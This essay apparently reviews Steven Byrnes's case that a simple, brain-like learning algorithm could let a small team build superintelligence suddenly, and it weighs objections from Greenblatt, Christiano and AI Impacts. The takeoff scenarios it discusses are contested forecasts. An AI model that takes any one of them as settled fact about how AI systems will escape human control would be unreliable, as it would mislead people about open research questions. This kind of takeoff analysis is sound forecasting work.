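Byrnes guesses that the new algorithm could train a human-level AI from scratch on roughly one consumer gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4, OpenAI's model from that period, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP. He expects researchers to use more hardware, about ten H100s (a common data-centre chip), and to finish in a couple of weeks. At full speed, ten H100s would need 23 days, which is close to his estimate. A commenter on the essay estimates that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computation. That is fifteen times Byrnes's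 figure, but it would still have cost only about $200,000 in 2025.

Byrnes also estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, which thirty people could do in a year. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of fast AI progress, the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes is much less sure when the discovery will come, and says "probably 5 to 25 years".

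### A sudden takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes borrows a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving the system.

Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff because the research will be easy enough for an ordinary group of human researchers to do. In a software intelligence explosion, by contrast, AI systems do the research, so the effort grows enormously.

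Byrnes thinks the remaining difficulty will be low because most of the work will come before the system impresses anyone. Language models reached useful abilities early by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in Go, and few people would care about it until it could do things that language models can't. Byrnes argues that whatever lets it reach human level will also let it improve further, with more training and a trivial amount of extra research. Developers could then add neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn. If the developers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would be much easier to use once someone understood in outline how the brain works.

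AI that improves itself would shorten this period slightly. In Byrnes's view, an AI that is good at AI research will be good at everything else too, so the important change will already have happened.

Even a simple algorithm might not lead to a fast takeoff, however. *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, an earlier essay, also holds that the brain's learning algorithm is very different from today's and would fit in a handful of scientific papers. But it allows up to ten years after publication for the algorithm to run at scale, and up to ten more before a start-up could afford to outdo the smartest person. One reader gave a 75% chance that the algorithm would fit in a handful of papers, but far less than 5% that it would run at scale within ten years of publication, because a neuron has thousands of connections and a transistor perhaps ten.

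### What the genome and evolution imply

The genome limits the algorithm's complexity less than it seems to, because an algorithm small enough to fit in the genome can still be much more complicated than anything in current AI. The genome has about three billion letters, or some 750 megabytes of information. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that only about one megabyte codes for the brain, but that would still fill around 500 pages of text. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long reply to Byrnes, thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, which took many years to develop.

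Evolution gives another reason to expect many parts. It makes small changes and keeps the useful ones, so each component of the brain's algorithm probably helped when it first appeared. Another commenter imagines twenty such innovations, each hard to discover and each making an AI somewhat smarter. Researchers might find a few, build a weak general AI, and then spend years on the rest.

Byrnes replies that an AI with only some of the parts would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would count it as impressive. A third commenter supports him by comparing AI to steam engines. Engineers developed them through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. This is a fair answer to the evolutionary argument, but it makes the speed of the takeoff depend on the order in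 which researchers find the parts, which nobody can know in advance.

The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker evidence. AI Impacts points out that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so the human lead in those fields doesn't show a jump in any trait evolution was selecting for. Humans may also owe their success largely to language and shared knowledge rather than to much better individual brains. If the main difference from chimpanzees is brain size, the comparison favours scaling an existing algorithm over finding a new one.

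People also disagree about whether the cortex is the part that AI lacks. One commenter, who had modelled a deeper part of the brain called the basal ganglia, thought the cortex does roughly what transformers do and that language models are missing the structures beneath it. If so, developers might reach general AI by adding to language models instead of replacing them. Byrnes answers that AI researchers already know the methods those structures use, such as temporal-difference learning, and apply them where they help.

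Another commenter cites Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter also infers a shared limit because newer designs, including Mamba and xLSTM, only match the transformer. But all of them learn by predicting text, so the limit could come from that training method. If Gershman is right that the brain's principles are not evident from brain data alone, more recordings of the cortex won't settle the matter soon.

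### What language models can do in late 2026

The premise about current AI has held up worst. In 2025 Byrnes wrote that imitation naturally limits language models to existing human knowledge, and that they would remain a convenient research tool, like a search engine. Since then a Claude model has found the core of a faster 3-SAT algorithm with no human input, and OpenAI's AI has solved hundreds of open problems. In mathematics, at least, language models have gone well beyond what people knew.

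Byrnes still thinks language models get most of their capability from imitation. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), he argues that a model learns something from every word-piece it imitates, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) needs orders of magnitude more text to teach it anything new. The arithmetic supports this. If a quarter of a model's answers are correct, finding out whether one answer is right provides about 0.8 bits of information. That is less than 0.0001 bits per word-piece for an answer of 10,000 word-pieces, while predicting ordinary text can supply a bit or more per word-piece.

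But a little information can change a model's abilities, as R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics showed. Even if reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning strategies it already learned from people, the model can still produce results that no one has found before.

The remaining part of the premise concerns long projects and efficient learning. A model that can finish a day's programming work is still far from running a company alone for years. Continual learning is also unsolved, and people seem to need much less data than models do. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that AI training has become much better at learning from few examples in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data.

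This gap in data is now the best evidence for a missing algorithm, but it has other possible explanations. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay from June 2026, objects to the familiar claim that teenagers learn to drive in thirty hours, because they have already spent nearly two decades seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Twenty years of waking life is about 117,000 hours, or almost 4,000 times the driving practice. Byrnes accepts that the comparison is unfair and says his point is only that AGI doesn't exist yet.

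*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes that brains differ from language models mainly in how they train. Brains may use far more connections than they need and make very large, noisy adjustments to them. This would make them perform poorly until late in training, then gain a good general understanding from little data. If so, the missing piece is a different way of running a familiar algorithm. AI could still improve suddenly, because a laboratory that tried this would see bad results until training was almost finished.

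### Would someone have found it already?

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano objected that small ideas rarely have large effects without much further work, and that larger rewards attract more people to look for such ideas. The more people have searched a field, the less likely they are to have missed something valuable and easy to find.

Byrnes concedes that such oversights are rare and offers a few examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. Suitcases and bats are minor products, and nobody was spending billions to improve them. He also mentions nuclear chain reactions, with some hesitation, because they first needed advances in physics. He suggests that AI may also need some missing piece of understanding. This is a better comparison, but physicists could see their subject advancing in the years before the chain reaction, and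 theories of the cortex show no similar progress.

Christiano's argument depends on what counts as the field. AI as a whole is crowded, but most of the money goes to language models, and far fewer people are trying to turn theories of the cortex into working programs. But Byrnes can't rely on neglect alone to explain why nobody has found the algorithm. He also says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, so he has to believe that an algorithm that is simple to state could still be very hard to find.

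AI Impacts considers the general version of this claim under the heading "one algorithm". A simple technology might take only one or a few steps to discover, and if it is also valuable, each step could be a huge advance. AI Impacts answers that society has invented many simple things but has still seen few large jumps. It would find the argument compelling if there were a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple among inventions, and if very simple inventions often caused jumps. Byrnes has offered a reason to think intelligence is unusually simple. Nobody seems to have tested whether very simple inventions often cause jumps, because AI Impacts' own dataset scores inventions on the novelty of their approach, not on their simplicity.

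AI Impacts also notes that deep learning may already be the one algorithm, and that we may only need more hardware to run it. Progress would then probably be gradual even though intelligence is simple. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page on this debate, discusses whether intelligence is one technology, like a car, or a name for many separate ones, like a city. A single discovery could complete it only if it is one technology.

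Yudkowsky rejected the appeal to history entirely in the 2021 discussion. He saw no reason why the sizes of ships and bridges should bear on whether a much better algorithm exists, which is a fact about the world. He is right about that, but past inventions show how often people make great leaps of insight, and so whether a path that needs one is likely to succeed before the others.

Carl Shulman, another participant, thought AI research would speed up greatly once AI could contribute to it. He said it would be a "separate, additional miracle" if an algorithm with no cruder forerunners also appeared at that time. For example, if such an algorithm has a 1% chance of appearing in any given year and the speedup lasts three years, the chance that it appears during the speedup is about 3%.

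This objection only partly applies to Byrnes's scenario, because his takeoff needs no feedback from AI research. The two events may not be independent either, since automated researchers could discover the algorithm. The 3-SAT result makes that easier to believe than it was in 2021. But in that case language models would have transformed research, and probably much else, before the new method arrived, whereas Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear in a world not wildly different from 2025.

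### Greenblatt's slower takeoff

Greenblatt accepts that a new kind of AI could speed up progress, but expects a worse version of it to come first. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a huge cluster could train a less efficient system that automates much of AI research.

Byrnes's own figures support this. An algorithm a thousand times less efficient than the one he describes would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a human-level AI, about as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A large company could therefore build such an AI while the algorithm was still very inefficient. The first impressive system would then come from an industry with big data centres, and other people would have some time to react.

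Byrnes asks defenders of a slow takeoff to name a bottleneck that would allow impressive results yet hold off superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt answers that the bottleneck is efficiency. He expects AI to take a while to go from being a thousand times less efficient than the brain to matching it, and doubts that the neuroscience literature would close the gap all at once.

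He also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. From published training curves, he estimates that ten times more compute improved such programs by two to four standard deviations of human Go ability. A strongly superhuman player is about 5.5 standard deviations above a skilled one, a gap he thinks would take 30 to 300 times more compute to close. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute near the top of the human range. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute. If training a system to the level of a skilled human took 2 × 10²² FLOP, a strongly superhuman one would need about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or forty times the compute used to train GPT-4. Byrnes could reply that running many copies of the skilled system at higher speed would achieve much of the same effect.

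Greenblatt's other main argument is that developers could combine the new algorithm with imitation of human text, which would produce useful results earlier and smooth out the takeoff. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because a system trained to imitate would start repeating a puzzling remark instead of asking what it means, as a person would. He compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played decently but were soon surpassed by a new method. Greenblatt points out that this comparison suggests language models will automate a lot of human work first. The comparison also fits a sudden takeoff poorly, because AlphaGo itself began by imitating human games and improved in stages over several years.

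### How quickly a new field reaches its ceiling

In February 2026 Byrnes added an argument from the history of language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* finds only modest gains from core learning methods after the transformer. Byrnes takes this as evidence that researchers who take up a machine learning task soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The competing view is that they need thousands of person-years to find a long series of improvements, which together make an enormous difference. If Byrnes is right, a new kind of AI should also reach its ceiling quickly.

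Much depends on how inefficient the first working version is. Byrnes thinks a tenfold inefficiency would hardly matter, since ten gaming cards are nearly as easy to get as one. A thousandfold inefficiency would matter a great deal. Removing it would take 26 years at his estimate of 30% improvement a year, or three years at Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold a year.

The inference from language models that progress quickly reaches a ceiling also depends on treating the transformer, the field's biggest advance, as a change of paradigm. But LSTMs were already predicting text, so the transformer could equally count as a large improvement at an existing task, and it took years to find.

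Byrnes calls his reading of the record "a big 'if'" and doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence. He adds that brain-like AI, unlike language models, would not depend on collections of training text, and that its training runs would be cheap enough to repeat often. If he is right, both differences would speed up research and make the history of language models a poorer guide to what would happen.

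### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show that a simple idea can stay hidden. Nobody had proved the conjecture, despite a $1 million prize and the promise of lasting fame. He argued that the proof might still be simple, because many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took great effort to find. A simple algorithm for intelligence could also be hard to find.

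Seventeen months later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it. The proof first appeared as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four separate computer checks found no errors. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), only 6.6% of the code was the final argument. The rest built the tools that argument needed, many of them established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean.

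Automatic trimming could remove only about 8% of the code. But five days after the release, a team at Anthropic working with Claude published a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, some 230 times shorter. Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. Anyone who judged the idea's difficulty by the length of the first proof would have greatly overestimated it, which supports Byrnes's warning against that kind of reasoning.

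The proof is still not simple. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The shorter accounts for human readers leave out the hard part. Rubinstein's working guide runs to 265 pages and reduces the main inequality to thirteen unproved hypotheses. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but does not derive the arithmetic bound it depends on. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow, and he may be right, since a long proof doesn't rule out a short one. As of early December 2026, though, the announced proof is long, so it is not yet an example of a simple idea that everyone had missed.

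The history of the proof partly supports Byrnes, because long failure was evidently a poor sign of how close a solution was. Mathematicians had failed for 167 years, and then the main work took about six weeks, by Alpöge's account. But the proof also drew on a great deal of existing mathematics. Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simpler setting and extending a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem. The proof recombined existing ideas but also added substantially to them, and a language model supplied many of the additions.

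Proofs also differ from learning algorithms in that they have to succeed all at once. An incomplete proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't partly prove it, but a partly correct learning algorithm usually learns something, and developers can sell it, improve it or combine it with other methods. The proof is therefore little evidence about whether AI would pass through useful intermediate stages.

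### Evidence that would change the odds

A theory of the cortex that worked as a program would support the hypothesis most directly. The program would have to learn several unrelated skills, such as vision, movement and language, using one set of learning rules, starting from random connections and without imitating a large body of human text. The evidence would be stronger if a small team built it with modest compute and then improved it greatly within months. Success with modest compute would also contradict Greenblatt, who expects the early versions to need a large cluster.

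If a language model, or a modest extension of one, passed Byrnes's company test, he would lose his main reason for expecting a different algorithm. Reliable continual learning in such a model would also weaken the case, as would experiments showing that people learn no faster than ordinary algorithms when their earlier experience doesn't help. If neuroscientists found that different parts of the cortex learn by many different rules, the algorithm might still fit in the genome but would hardly be simple.

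A run of useful but inefficient brain-like systems would count against the sudden takeoff and leave the simple core hypothesis itself untouched.

The absence of any sign of the new method is harder to interpret, because Byrnes expects it to look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence. Suppose someone gives his hypothesis a 30% chance and spreads the discovery evenly over his range of 5 to 25 years from 2025. If nothing has happened by 2035, a quarter of that range has passed, and their estimate should fall only to about 24%. Progress in language models will probably test his view sooner. He wrote in 2025 that we would find out "quite soon" whether they could reach superintelligence, and their results in mathematics have so far gone against his expectations.
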